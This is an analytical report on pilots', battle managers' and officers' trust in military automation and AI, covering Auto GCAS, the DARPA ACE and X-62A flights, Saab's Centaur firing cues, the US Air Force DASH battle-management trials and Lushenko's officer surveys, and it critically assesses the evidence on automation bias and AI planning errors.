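Very high trust also has risks. Lyons and colleagues warned that pilots might fly more aggressively if they expected Auto GCAS to save them, or use the chevrons to judge how close to the ground they could go. By the third year, pilots were using the chevrons in training and operations for gun attacks on ground targets. This could be a sensible use of good information or the habit the researchers feared. Telling which would require knowing whether pilots now pulled up later than before.

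### How many pilots it has saved

Lockheed Martin credits Auto GCAS with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Neither count is dated, and Lockheed Martin's page still describes the system's 2019 introduction on the F-35 as a future event, so the true number may well be higher now.

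The individual saves are fairly convincing, because in several cases the pilot was unconscious. Popular Science describes two pilots who passed out over Nevada about six months apart, one of whom was at about 2,600 feet when the system engaged. The often-repeated 98% figure is weaker evidence. It is the share of past crashes that the designers expected the system to prevent, so it doesn't measure performance in service.

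Other air forces are now buying Auto GCAS. Taiwan had not yet installed the system when it lost an F-16V at sea in January 2026, and its defence minister hopes to finish fitting it to the fleet by the end of 2027, according to NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026). A former F-16 instructor told the same outlet that the crash should not be blamed on the missing system, because Auto GCAS relies on a mission computer that can itself fail. Israel ordered the system for its F-16s in December 2026, according to Walla's *בעשרות מיליוני דולרים* (2026). These purchases show that governments have confidence in Auto GCAS, but they are weak evidence of what Taiwanese or Israeli pilots think of it.

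### Measuring trust in an AI dogfighter

Auto GCAS controls the aircraft for only a few seconds. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, originally wanted its Air Combat Evolution programme (ACE) to test whether pilots would let software fly a whole dogfight while they did something else. Defense One's *US Military Testing Whether Human Pilots Can Trust Robot Wingmen* (2019) reports that the agency expected pilots to command groups of drones from the cockpit, and chose dogfighting as a demanding test of trust between people and software.

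Researchers took some of the trust measurements in an L-29, a two-seat jet trainer flown by the University of Iowa's Operator Performance Laboratory. According to *Automating Flight Control*, a reposted account of the programme, the AI generated control inputs and a safety pilot carried them out. Sensors in the cockpit recorded the test pilot's physiological responses, and researchers tracked where the pilot's head was pointing. DARPA also considered a measure from self-driving cars, the distance travelled between human takeovers.

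These measures capture reliance more directly than a questionnaire does, but they are hard to interpret. A pilot's heart may race because of the G-forces, and a pilot who takes back control may have noticed a real mistake. Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human* explains that the contractor SoarTech first built a model of trust from pilots' actions and physiological data. Its next step was to compare that trust with what the AI could do, which is necessary to tell whether a relaxed pilot trusts the AI as much as it deserves or is complacent.

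In a later experiment, partly funded by ACE, pilots did combat-related tasks during live aerial manoeuvres while an AI appeared to be flying, though its control was simulated (Smith and Schnell, 2026, *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*). When the researchers added a system that guided pilots' attention between the AI and their other tasks, task performance and trust rose and mental workload fell. Measured results from real flights are rare in this field. These suggest that pilots can do useful work while software flies, as long as something helps them decide when to check on it. However, the rise in trust was good only if the AI deserved it, and the experiment can't show whether it did because the AI's control was simulated.

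### What the X-62A flights tested

ACE's best-known flights used the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 trainer. In September 2023, AI agents flew it in dogfights against a human opponent for the first time, according to Aerospace America. The flights tested whether software trained to fight could control a real fighter in close combat. A person sat in the cockpit throughout for safety.

The commandant of the Air Force Test Pilot School said the AI agents had "performed well in general" (Breaking Defense, 2024), but officials would not disclose how often the agents won or lost, citing national security. Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, called the work "a transformational moment" in a statement from Edwards Air Force Base and announced that he would fly in the aircraft himself.

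Kendall's plan showed striking confidence in the AI, but only with a safety pilot aboard, a protection the pilot of a single-seat fighter would not have. The official statements don't include how much the safety pilots trusted the agents or how closely they watched them. A safety pilot's job is to distrust the software enough to catch its errors, so a flight with one aboard is a good test of whether the AI can fly but is poor evidence of whether anyone would rely on it in combat.

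### Did an AI tell a Gripen pilot to fire?

In June 2025 the Swedish manufacturer Saab and the German defence company Helsing announced that an AI agent called Centaur had flown a Gripen E fighter. According to Saab (2025), Centaur controlled the aircraft as it manoeuvred against opponents beyond visual range, and "cued the pilot to fire". Cueing a pilot to fire is much closer to a weapons decision than anything Auto GCAS does.

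The flights took place over the Baltic between 28 May and 3 June. In the third flight, Centaur faced a crewed Gripen D. The weapons were simulated, so nobody launched a missile on the software's advice, according to The War Zone's *Saab’s Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements*. Defence Industry Europe's *Helsing’s AI agent Centaur successfully tested on Saab Gripen E fighter* reports that the Swedish defence procurement agency commissioned the tests and that a safety pilot was aboard to take over if necessary.

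The accounts differ on two points. Saab wrote of three flights in which Centaur had control. Shephard Media's *Saab and Helsing hail world-first as Gripen E aircraft flies with ‘Centaur’* (2025) reported that the companies conducted the first two "via a simulator" and that in the third a pilot followed Centaur's commands. The first difference may come from a garbled description of real flights against simulated opponents. The second is harder to explain, and it matters because a pilot who carries out each command can refuse one more easily than a pilot who has handed over the controls.

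The reports also describe the advice differently. Saab used the word "cued", while Defence Industry Europe wrote that Centaur "issued fire commands". Unlike a cue, which leaves the pilot to judge the shot, a command implies that someone or something has already judged it.

Breaking Defense also reported the firing cue, but attributed it to Saab, and no outside evaluator appears to have confirmed it. The claim is plausible, since fighter software routinely calculates when a missile can reach a target. Centaur presumably added the ability to manoeuvre into position for the shot and then advise taking it. Even if the announcement is entirely correct, it establishes only that the software produced a cue. The companies gave no figures on how many cues were wrong, how many the pilot rejected or how much the pilot trusted them. The opponent was also a known aircraft in a planned exercise, so the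 pilot did not have to wonder whether it was friendly.

Saab wants software like this to reduce pilots' workload, according to Janes. That hope is reasonable, but the announcement included no workload measurements.

### Uncrewed aircraft beside a piloted fighter

Air forces also plan to fly uncrewed combat aircraft, which the United States calls Collaborative Combat Aircraft, alongside piloted fighters. A pilot who commands several of them has to judge their advice as well as fly. Two experiments have measured how pilots cope, but both used simulators, so they can't establish how much work the aircraft would create in a real flight.

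Scielzo and Lin (2025), in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, put 14 military pilots and 14 people with almost no flying experience in an F-16 simulator. Both researchers work for CAE, which makes simulators and paid for the study. Each participant directed four uncrewed aircraft from a tablet and had to destroy enemy air-defence radars while ignoring decoys. The software combined the aircraft's sensor readings into a confidence score for each of five contacts. Under the mission's rules, a score above 80% was a recommendation to attack. Participants could also open each aircraft's readings to check the score.

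Each participant flew four missions. In one mission all the recommendations were good, and in another all were bad. In the other two, the recommendations changed partway through, from three good to two bad or from three bad to two good. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5 as they flew, and learned after each decision whether they had been right.

Trust averaged 3.82 in the missions that were good or started well, and 2.37 in the other two. Participants also followed the recommendations more often in the better missions, so their reliance shifted in the right direction. The tablet showed the readings they needed to check the scores, but this did not fully protect them from bad advice, and they identified fewer contacts correctly in the worse missions.

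Scielzo and Lin conclude that early accuracy anchored people's trust for the rest of a mission. If so, a system that starts well and then fails would be especially dangerous. However, the first three recommendations were also the majority of the five, so trust could equally have depended on how many were good overall. For two of the missions, a table in the paper also gives a different sequence from the text, though the trust ratings fit the text better.

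The experiment provides less evidence about workload. The researchers tried to raise it by having fishing boats turn hostile, but conceded that this may not have been demanding enough. In one mission, people who reported a higher workload followed fewer recommendations and identified fewer contacts correctly. The other missions did not show this relationship.

The pilots scored higher than the novices on a general questionnaire about willingness to trust technology (3.96 against 3.58 out of 5). This doesn't fit the idea that fighter pilots are naturally suspicious of machines, although the pilots were on average about 17 years older than the novices.

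Lyons's team ran the other experiment, the simulated strike with four drones. Dolan (2024) reports in *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* that 13 pilots each flew six scenarios, four of which included an unreliable aircraft. The unreliable aircraft raised the pilots' workload, and the more a pilot trusted an aircraft, the less workload the pilot reported from it. A faulty uncrewed aircraft could therefore take up a pilot's attention even if the pilot never sends it to attack.

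In both experiments the pilot authorised the attack. Neither compared this with letting the uncrewed aircraft fire without permission, so they don't show which would be safer. They do show how little a pilot's authority could mean in practice. Under the rules in Scielzo and Lin's simulator, a number on a tablet became a recommendation to attack. A pilot who approves the attack without opening the sensor readings adds little to the decision, much like the Patriot operators who approved the system's label.

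### Does trust in collision avoidance carry over to shooting?

The pilots in Lyons's simulator seemed to judge each drone separately, although an experiment with only 13 pilots could have missed a modest loss of trust in the good drones. If pilots keep their judgments this separate, their trust in Auto GCAS should not automatically extend to an AI that advises them to fire. That would be good, because the two jobs differ in ways that affect how much trust each system deserves.

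Auto GCAS works from a stored map of the ground, which does not move. A target moves, and it might be a decoy or a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. Auto GCAS can also safely wait until a crash is almost certain, because physics determines the last moment at which the aircraft can recover. A pilot in combat rarely knows the last safe moment to shoot, since it depends on when the enemy fires, so waiting for better evidence may be fatal.

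Mistakes also have very different consequences. Many pilots could tolerate three unwanted recoveries in 1,000 hours, because an unwanted recovery usually just loses a few seconds and spoils a manoeuvre. The same rate of wrong advice to fire could kill allied crews. Successes and mistakes are also easier to confirm with Auto GCAS. When it saves someone, there may be a video by the evening. After a missile launch, establishing what the target was can take days, and if the software wrongly advises against a shot and the enemy leaves, nobody may ever learn that the advice was wrong.

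Surveys can't easily fill this gap. *Make Automation G.R.E.A.T (Again)*, a study of future French fighter cockpits, notes how hard it is to picture working with a system that does not exist yet. Pilots who disliked the idea of Auto GCAS changed their minds after flying with it, and pilots who like the sound of an AI in a briefing could come to dislike it after using it.

The methods used to develop Auto GCAS could carry over to firing cues better than pilots' trust in it. Its designers measured what pilots would tolerate before setting when the system would activate, showed pilots when it was about to act, and explained its early errors. A fair test of a firing cue would need friendly aircraft among the targets, some without a working IFF, and enough wrong cues to show whether pilots reject them. If Saab or an air force published every cue from such a trial, including those pilots refused,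 outsiders could begin to judge how much trust the software deserves.

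## The US Air Force's trials of AI advice for air battle managers, 2025

In the US Air Force, air battle managers follow a fight on displays and direct the aircraft in it. Before a pilot attacks a target, they do much of the work of deciding what to do about it and which aircraft and weapon to send. They usually have more time than a ship's crew facing a missile, but they may have to make many such decisions at once.

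In April, July and September 2025 the Air Force ran three trials in Las Vegas, called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), to find out whether AI could do part of this job. Software companies and a team of military programmers wrote tools that only gave advice, and battle managers tried them in simulated combat. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* describes the goal as an AI staff officer that drafts plans rather than an AI commander that gives orders.

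### From a threat to a ranked list

Captain Steven Mohan, a battle manager in the July trial, explained in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* that to meet a request to bomb something, he may need one weapon on one aircraft, a second on another, an intelligence aircraft in support and a data link between them. Finding all of these takes time. The battle manager must also consider the weather, the risk to civilians and which friendly forces are available.

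The Air Force has broken command and control into 52 decisions, 13 of them in battle management, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces*. Each trial dealt with one decision, and each decision's result feeds into the next. The table follows an invented problem, an enemy missile launcher near the route of a planned air strike, through all three decisions.

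| Trial | What the software had to do | Possible output for the launcher |
|---|---|---|
| April | Work out which actions are possible, permitted and desirable | Destroy it, jam its radar, or send the strike around it |
| July | Rank the weapons or other means for an action | To destroy it: a fighter with an infrared-guided weapon, a bomber with a long-range missile, or a Navy destroyer's missile |
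| September | Add everything else needed to carry out the attack | For the bomber: a route, a launch time, a tanker, and an aircraft to jam the radar |

The last row describes a course of action, a plan that assigns aircraft, ships or weapons to a tactical problem and sets the timing and route. Officials also used the term for the weapon choices in the July trial, which makes their figures harder to compare.

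With five suitable weapons, six groups of supporting aircraft and ten possible times of attack (invented figures), there are 5 × 6 × 10 = 300 possible plans for this one launcher. Software can score all of them, while a person works out a few promising ones. In the July trial, the tools copied each incoming task and ranked the available weapons, often with reasons. Senior Airman Besner Carranza told DefenseScoop that this helped because battle managers get so many tasks at once.

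### What the Air Force reported

The official figures come from press releases. For the April trial, Henley (2025), a public affairs writer for the Air Force, explains in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* that battle managers first worked through a scenario without AI, then faced similar scenarios with the new tools. The July figures come from the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, and the September figures come from Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*.

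| | April | July | September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Average decision time fell to a seventh | Recommendations in under ten seconds | Plans in under a minute; people took about 19 minutes |
| Quantity | Three times as many valid solutions | 30 times as many options | No figure |
| Quality | Errors "on par with human error" | Accuracy on a par with people's | Best tool's plans 97% viable; people's 48% |

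The April speed figure measures how fast people worked with the tools, which is what matters most for a real headquarters. But the same battle managers had already practised on a similar scenario, so some of the gain may have come from experience. It would have been a fairer test if half of them had used the tools first.

Accounts of how much faster the software was in the July trial are hard to reconcile. Major General Robert Claude, who represents the Space Force on the team that led the trials, said the software generated ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while people took 16 minutes to produce three (The War Zone, *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*). Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) divided the number of plans by the time taken and called the software 400 times faster. Colonel John Ohlund,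 the team's director, told DefenseScoop that it was 16 times faster, and Carranza said the process took about ten minutes without the software.

These figures may describe different stages of the work. For example, the software might have calculated hundreds of options and displayed ten, and the sixteen-fold figure might include the time a person took to choose. The Air Force has not explained why the figures differ. The tools were clearly much faster than people at producing options, but it is unclear by how much.

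The July claim about accuracy is even harder to interpret, because the Air Force did not publish how accurate the people were. The release also says that in one case 70% of the recommendations the tool gave the battle managers were valid. The Air Force estimated that a single change to an algorithm would have raised this to more than 90%.

### 97% against 48%

The September result is the most striking, but how strongly it supports choosing the software's plan over the staff's depends on what "viable" means. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* reports that the Air Force evaluated the plans, but neither that article nor the official release names the judges or gives their criteria. A plan might count as viable because the aircraft have enough fuel and the weapon can reach the target, or because an experienced officer would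 be willing to order it. Software should do much better on the first standard than on the second. If the judges knew which plans came from software, they may also have favored them, since the team that evaluated the tools had an interest in their success.

The release does not give the number of plans either, but the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Scores of 97% and 48%, rounded to whole numbers, require at least 29 and 21 plans respectively. Even samples that small would very rarely produce such a gap by chance if the plans were independent. However, plans from the same tool or crew tend to share faults, so the uncertainty is larger than a calculation that assumes independence would suggest.

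A bigger problem is that the Air Force compared the best tool with people in general. Seven teams took part, six from industry and one from the military, and the scores of the weaker tools are not public. If the other six averaged 55% (an invented figure), the average for all seven would be 61%, which is not so far above the human score of 48%. Comparing only the best tool is reasonable if the Air Force would buy only that one, but it should then test the tool again on new problems, because the winner of a single contest often owes part of its score to luck.

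The human participants also faced serious disadvantages. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that the trial deliberately took them outside their normal training. Most knew air operations, but the problems also involved space, cyber and naval forces, including a disabled Navy ship that needed protection. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The participants had an hour to solve the problems, after reading about 20 pages of instructions and spreadsheets of weapon data. The data were unclassified approximations of the real figures, so even their knowledge from work may have been of limited use.

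The tools received the same documents, but the company behind the best one had first done a good deal of work to standardise the data, adjust the spreadsheets and translate the written guidance into a form its software could use. In a war, somebody would have to repeat this work whenever the data changed, and the comparison of 19 minutes with one minute presumably leaves out the time it takes.

The result is still useful. A real war could easily force junior staff to use unfamiliar weapons in a hurry, and people under pressure did forget or misremember what they had read. Good software with well-prepared data seems to have been an advantage on those problems. The figures are much weaker evidence that the software would beat experienced planners at their ordinary work.

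The published September figures also compare battle managers with the tools, rather than battle managers working alone with those using the tools. Battle managers did use the tools, but there is no published figure for how many of the plans they chose with that help were viable. The share could be higher than 97%, if they caught some of the software's mistakes, or lower, if they made good plans worse. The July trial did compare people working alone with people using the software, according to the U.S. Department of War, but the speed and quantity figures the department released describe what the machines produced. Air Force researchers collected data on performance, workload and teamwork that might show how people do with and without the tools, but they do not appear to have published a full report on any of the three trials.

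### Plans that leave something out

Claude's account was more cautious than the press releases. He said the July plans "weren't necessarily completely viable", and cited a tool that proposed an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud, which can hide the target from the weapon's sensor. Mohan said the tools had also produced inaccurate results and failed to recognise a particular message. The software could still have been as accurate as people, as claimed, if people also made many mistakes.

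In Claude's example, the software left out a fact about the weather. The War Zone calls such errors hallucinations, though the word usually means that an AI has made something up, such as a weapon that does not exist. An expert may well notice an invented weapon at once, but everything in the infrared plan is real. Breaking Defense points out that subtle errors like this are harder to catch and take more expertise to correct.

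Ohlund said his team saw no hallucinations in September. This is encouraging, but even the best tool produced some plans that were not viable. The trial may also have been a weak test of the mistake that Claude described. Henley reports that the simulation did not fully include weather, so the organisers added effects such as closed airfields and delays by hand.

Claude blamed the July errors partly on the two-week schedule, which left no time to build in all the checks. He expected future tools to account for factors like cloud. They probably will, because a rule against using infrared weapons in thick cloud is easy to write once somebody has thought of it. Errors will be harder to prevent when they involve factors that nobody has thought of yet.

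### Checking thousands of options

In July, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 for each problem. If a person took 30 seconds to check each solution (a figure assumed for illustration), checking 300 would take two and a half hours and checking all 6,000 would take 50 hours. Battle managers will look at only the top few, so the software's ranking will largely determine the decision before a person sees any of the solutions. Officers in the Navy's response manager experiment tended to order what was on the list in front of them, and a ranked list could well have the same effect on battle managers.

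Extra options give less protection than their number suggests. Suppose that 30% of a tool's recommendations are invalid. If the errors were unrelated, the chance that the top three were all invalid would be

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7%.

But if the software has ignored the cloud, the top three plans may all use infrared weapons and fail for the same reason, and the next 50 may fail too. Three different kinds of plan, such as an air strike, a missile from a ship and a detour, would be more useful to a commander than 300 versions of the same strike.

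How many bad plans get through depends on the software's accuracy and the checker's skill, not on the length of the list. Suppose that a battle manager reads down the list and takes the first plan that looks sound, approving every valid plan and catching four out of five invalid ones. With a tool that is right 70% of the time, the share of approved plans that are bad is

(0.30 × 0.20) ÷ (0.70 + 0.30 × 0.20) ≈ 8%.

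For a tool that is right 97% of the time, it is about 0.6%. These figures assume that the checker is equally good in both cases. That is optimistic, because automation bias may well increase as errors become rarer.

Checking also cuts into the time saved. By Claude's figures, people need about five minutes to write each plan. If checking one takes a minute, a battle manager who wants to compare ten of the software's plans needs ten minutes, against 16 minutes to write three. That saving is useful but far less than 400-fold. Accepting the first sound plan saves much more time, so a busy crew has a strong incentive to do that.

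The AI's most valuable suggestions may be the hardest for battle managers to check. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that he would by default send a reconnaissance aircraft to investigate something, when a satellite might do it without endangering a crew. He liked being offered options he would not have thought of, but said he lacked the training to make full use of other services' systems. A battle manager without that training can see the advantage of using a satellite but cannot tell whether it will pass overhead in time.

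In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, Major General Luke Cropsey, who runs the Air Force's battle-management programmes, suggests keeping the uses of AI narrow at first, so that people still have a good idea of what the answer should look like and can second-guess it. This is sensible, but it conflicts with one purpose of the trials, which was to find help with problems that people cannot solve well themselves. Sending each part of a plan to somebody who knows it could ease the conflict. A naval officer would check the destroyer's part, for example, and a Space Force officer the satellite's. This would be slower than having one person approve the whole plan, but might still be faster than planning from scratch.

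First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen began the September trial as a sceptic. She told Henley that some of the plans were about "80% solutions", and that using them as a starting point had increased her trust. Her attitude seems well calibrated, since she trusted the software to begin a plan but not to finish it. But finding and supplying the missing 20% takes time, and a crew that is falling behind might skip that step. There is also no published measure of how often she and the others rejected a bad plan.

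### The trials of 2026

In May 2026 the Air Force combined all three decisions in one trial, called MASH. Software from different companies handled each stage, and a program built by the Air Force Research Laboratory passed the results between them. Henley reports in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* that Captain Adam Sochia said one task had taken his team 50 minutes to an hour a week earlier, and that with the tool they could do five or six. This is one crew's account rather than a measured average, and the team had also had a week's practice. Analysts were still working on the data when DefenseScoop published Ohlund's comments on the trial in *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*.

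If Sochia's figures are typical, each task took his team about ten minutes. That is enough time to check a plan carefully, and far more than the Patriot crew had before they fired on the Tornado. But commanders may use the time saved to order more attacks, leaving less time to check each one. After the July trial, Ohlund had already welcomed being able to pursue several targets at once.

Linking the tools also lets errors build up. If each of the three stages were right 90% of the time and their errors were unrelated, only

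0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 73%

of the final plans would be free of error. A battle manager who sees only the finished plan might check the route and the tanker without noticing that the first tool had proposed the wrong action. Showing the result of each stage would help.

The crews saw the same screen whichever company's software was running behind it. Henley presents this as an advantage, and it does make the system easier to learn. But it could also make it harder for crews to judge how far to trust the advice. If the Air Force replaces one company's tool with another's, a battle manager who has spent months learning where the old one goes wrong may not realise that the new one makes different mistakes. The screen should at least show that the software has changed.

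Ohlund said that air battle managers have no authority to order a space or cyber operation, so they prepare a list of options for the commander who does. That commander may assume that the battle manager has checked every option, much as officers assumed that an analyst had examined the Chinese ship's cargo.

Henley (2026), in *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration*, describes another trial in July 2026, in which tools recommended actions against targets and generated courses of action. The organisers changed the rules of engagement during the simulation, which is a good test of whether software keeps proposing attacks that are no longer allowed. Henley gives no results for this test and no other performance figures. Crews and companies could see measurements of their performance after each run. Quick feedback helps programmers fix mistakes, but it also encourages them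 to improve whatever the Air Force measures. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, warns military planners against relying too much on numerical measures and algorithmic output.

Ohlund says the trials are moving towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Real commanders face many such problems, but experienced officers may disagree about whether a plan is viable, which makes a figure like 97% harder to produce honestly. The Air Force would need several judges who do not know which plans came from software, and would need to publish how often they disagreed.

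## What senior officers and strike controllers say they would trust

The battle managers in Las Vegas had used the software before they gave their opinion of it. When senior officers decide what to buy and what rules to write, they often have to judge such tools without using them. Surveys are the main evidence of what these officers would trust.

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports a survey of officers attending the US Army War College and the US Naval War College, the group from which the military draws its generals and admirals. Paul Lushenko, an Army officer who teaches at the Army college, ran the survey in October 2023. Nearly a hundred officers gave usable answers. Each rated nine hypothetical systems, producing more than 800 ratings, according to his earlier account for West Point's Modern War Institute.

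### How the survey separates one feature from another

Lushenko used a conjoint survey, in which people rate whole packages of features and the researcher then works out how much each feature contributed to the ratings. This avoids relying on direct questions about what matters to officers, who may answer that everything does or say what they think their superiors want to hear. He asked officers to imagine a large war in which US Army forces adopt a new AI-enabled technology against an enemy of similar strength. The officers read a list of nine features describing the technology and rated their trust in it from 1 (strong distrust) to 5 (strong trust).

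Lushenko rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1, so 0.5 is neutral and one step on the officers' scale is 0.25. The table's middle column shows a made-up example of a system an officer might have seen, based on Lushenko's list of features. The last column gives his results, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Feature | Sample system | Average trust |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | In the air | About 0.65 on the ground, in the air or in space |
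| Purpose | Strikes | Collecting intelligence 0.68 (0.64–0.72); protection 0.66 (0.62–0.69) |
| Precision | Maximum | Maximum 0.70 (0.67–0.73); substantial 0.62 (0.59–0.65); moderate 0.59 (0.56–0.63) |
| Autonomy | Full | Shared control 0.68 (0.65–0.71); full autonomy 0.59 (0.56–0.62) |
| Civilian deaths | 0–2 | Highest number 0.47 (0.43–0.50) |
| Soldiers saved | 20–22 | Lowest number 0.58 (0.54–0.61) |
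| Contribution to the mission | Medium | High 0.67 (0.64–0.70) |
| Regulation | None | International 0.67 (0.64–0.70); American 0.66 (0.63–0.69) |
| Other users | France | About 0.65 whichever country also used it |

Suppose an officer gives this system a 3 and then gives a 4 to a less precise system under shared control that collects intelligence. These two ratings can't show which difference raised the officer's trust. But the survey software chose every feature at random, so over hundreds of ratings the fully autonomous systems were about as precise, as deadly and as well regulated as the rest. Any remaining gap in average trust must come from autonomy or from chance:

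effect of full autonomy = 0.59 − 0.68 = −0.09

The gap is about a third of a point on the five-point scale. If autonomy made no difference, a gap this large would appear by chance in fewer than one in a thousand surveys.

### What moved the officers

Civilian deaths had by far the largest effect. Systems that killed the most civilians scored 0.31 lower than those that killed two or fewer, a drop of more than one full step. Maximum precision added 0.11 compared with moderate precision, and international regulation added about 0.09 compared with none. High value to the mission added only 0.05 compared with medium value. Using the system to collect intelligence rather than for strikes added 0.07, and using it for protection added 0.05, although the protection result could more easily be chance (*p* < 0.10).

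The drop in officers' ratings when civilians die is hard to interpret as a loss of trust in the machine. Before rating the system, the officers learned how many people it would kill, but a captain deciding whether to fire doesn't know the outcome. Some of the drop probably reflects disapproval of the result rather than doubt that the software works. One officer would accept civilian deaths if the system saved at least as many American soldiers, a moral judgement that would apply equally to an ordinary bomb.

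Mild trust with strong conditions seems a better description of the officers as a group than Lushenko's conclusion that they remain sceptical of AI. Some were sceptical, including one who wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." But nearly all the averages in the table are above the neutral point, including the one for full autonomy. Only the systems that killed the most civilians scored below it, and only slightly.

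Lushenko also stresses international regulation, but the officers trusted systems under American regulation almost as much, and the difference was not statistically significant. The survey supports the narrower claim that officers prefer some outside regulation to none. Officers who favoured congressional approval for AI also trusted it more, but because that opinion was not randomly assigned, some other difference between the officers may explain their greater trust.

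The answers were fairly consistent. Lushenko showed each officer the same system before and after the nine ratings, and the two answers agreed 87% of the time. But he used a convenience sample, and he warns that it doesn't represent the US military as a whole, or the Army or Navy. Some combinations of features were also odd, such as a communications relay that causes civilian deaths.

The article does not compare the Army and Naval War Colleges, so it gives no evidence that naval officers trust AI more or less than Army officers do. The sample had fewer than a hundred people, so only a large difference would have been easy to detect. A comparison would also have needed data on each officer's service, because both colleges admit students from other services. None of the invented systems was a ship.

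### A war-room study with a battlefield question

The 2026 article is about strategic-level deliberation, in which senior leaders debate whether and how to use force. This is very different from a watch team deciding whether a contact is hostile. But the survey question described Army forces adopting a technology in a war and did not mention advice to leaders. In his January 2024 account of the same survey, Lushenko presented the results as evidence about working with machines on the battlefield.

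He argues that senior officers probably use similar criteria at every level of war, and suggests that researchers who disagree repeat the survey with explicitly strategic scenarios. His assumption is reasonable for features such as precision, but untested. Because of how the question was worded, the results may apply more to battlefield equipment than to an automated adviser in the war room, though they don't describe a ship's identification software either.

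At the same two colleges in the same month, Lushenko ran a related survey that covered tactical uses. *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (Lushenko, 2023) describes four scenarios, each of which paired a tactical or strategic decision with human or machine oversight. A baseline group read a scenario that specified neither the type of decision nor the type of oversight. Each officer read one scenario and rated their trust in the technology and their support for it.

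Officers trusted strategic AI under machine oversight least, at 18.8% below the baseline group. Their trust in strategic AI under human oversight was 10.5% below the baseline, but this difference was not significant in every analysis. The most useful result for combat is that officers supported tactical AI under machine oversight, in which software directs people during a fight, more than the other three uses. They also supported it significantly more than they trusted it.

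The two answers can be consistent, although Lushenko calls them a trust paradox. An officer may doubt the software and still want it because people are too slow to stop a missile, much as a ship's captain may switch on an automatic mode for lack of a better choice. Lushenko also suggests that officers feel obliged to support ideas that the Army and Navy are already building into their plans.

The two surveys also differ on how rivalry affects trust. In the 2023 results, officers who thought other countries' adoption of AI forced the United States to follow tended to trust AI more. In the conjoint survey, telling officers that China or Russia had the same technology made no significant difference to their trust. The conjoint result is better evidence about cause because the survey randomly assigned which country each officer read about. The 2023 pattern may arise because people who already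 like AI also worry more about falling behind.

In November 2023 Lushenko gave the conjoint survey to nearly 500 American university students training to become officers. According to the Modern War Institute article, they trusted the systems more than the senior officers did and were more willing to accept less accurate ones, particularly when these contributed most to the mission. If they keep that attitude, they may be readier to use a system like the Patriot of 2003, which was very effective against missiles but dangerous to friendly aircraft.

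### Strike controllers and the distant pilot

Troops under attack can call for an air strike near their own position, where a small error could kill them. In the US military, a joint terminal attack controller on the ground directs the aircraft, and a joint fires observer can help with targeting information. For *Trust, Confidence, and the Future of Warfare*, Macdonald and Schneider (2018) asked about 450 controllers and observers from all the services whether they preferred aircraft with a pilot aboard or armed drones. They collected the answers between 2014 and early 2015, so this evidence is much older than Lushenko's.

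*Trust, Troops, and Reapers* (Anderson, Blair and colleagues, 2018) quotes a passage reporting that almost 90% of respondents preferred a pilot aboard in scenarios with the enemy nearby and a high risk of friendly fire. *Fuzzy Thinking about Drones* (Askonas and Howard, 2018) reports that the preference fell to 63% when both the aircrew and the ground troops were in great danger.

The drones in the survey were Predators and Reapers, each flown by a person at a ground station who talks to the controller by radio, just as a fighter pilot does. The survey therefore measured distrust of distance at least as much as distrust of machines, and it contains little evidence about how controllers would treat an algorithm's advice to fire. In interviews, controllers said they would rather have one A-10 attack aircraft with a pilot aboard than ten flown remotely. The obvious difference between the aircraft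 was where the pilot sat, although Askonas and Howard point out that the controllers knew the ordinary A-10 and had to imagine the remote version.

A pilot's distance from the fight can matter for practical reasons. CNAS (2018), a Washington think tank, argued that drone pilots had a "soda straw" view, sharp but too narrow to show the target's surroundings, and that better drones could fix this. Macdonald and Schneider thought better equipment would not be enough, because troops also wanted a pilot who shared their danger. Such a pilot may care more but may also stay away from heavy fire, while a remote pilot can fly into it and risk only the aircraft. Askonas and Howard found only one documented case in Iraq and Afghanistan of a drone hitting American troops, compared with dozens involving piloted aircraft. There were many more piloted aircraft, so these counts don't show which kind was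 safer per strike.

The evidence that experience with drones reduces distrust of them is weak. On average, only 20% of the strikes that respondents had controlled involved drones. Those with a higher share were slightly more likely to prefer drones, but a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 31% of the time if experience had no effect. Preference for drones was twice as high among people who had talked more than average with drone crews before a strike, a difference that would arise by chance about 11% of the time if these conversations had no effect. Macdonald and Schneider rightly treat both results as tentative.

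### Did the controllers act on their preference?

Anderson and colleagues, several of whom flew drones, thought the survey clashed with what controllers did in combat. During the fighting against the Islamic State in Sirte, Libya, more than 70% of Reaper strikes were "danger close", meaning close enough to friendly forces to put them at significant risk of injury, and some landed within 25 metres of them. In Manbij, Syria, drones fired more than 300 missiles and carried out about 40% of the coalition's air strikes.

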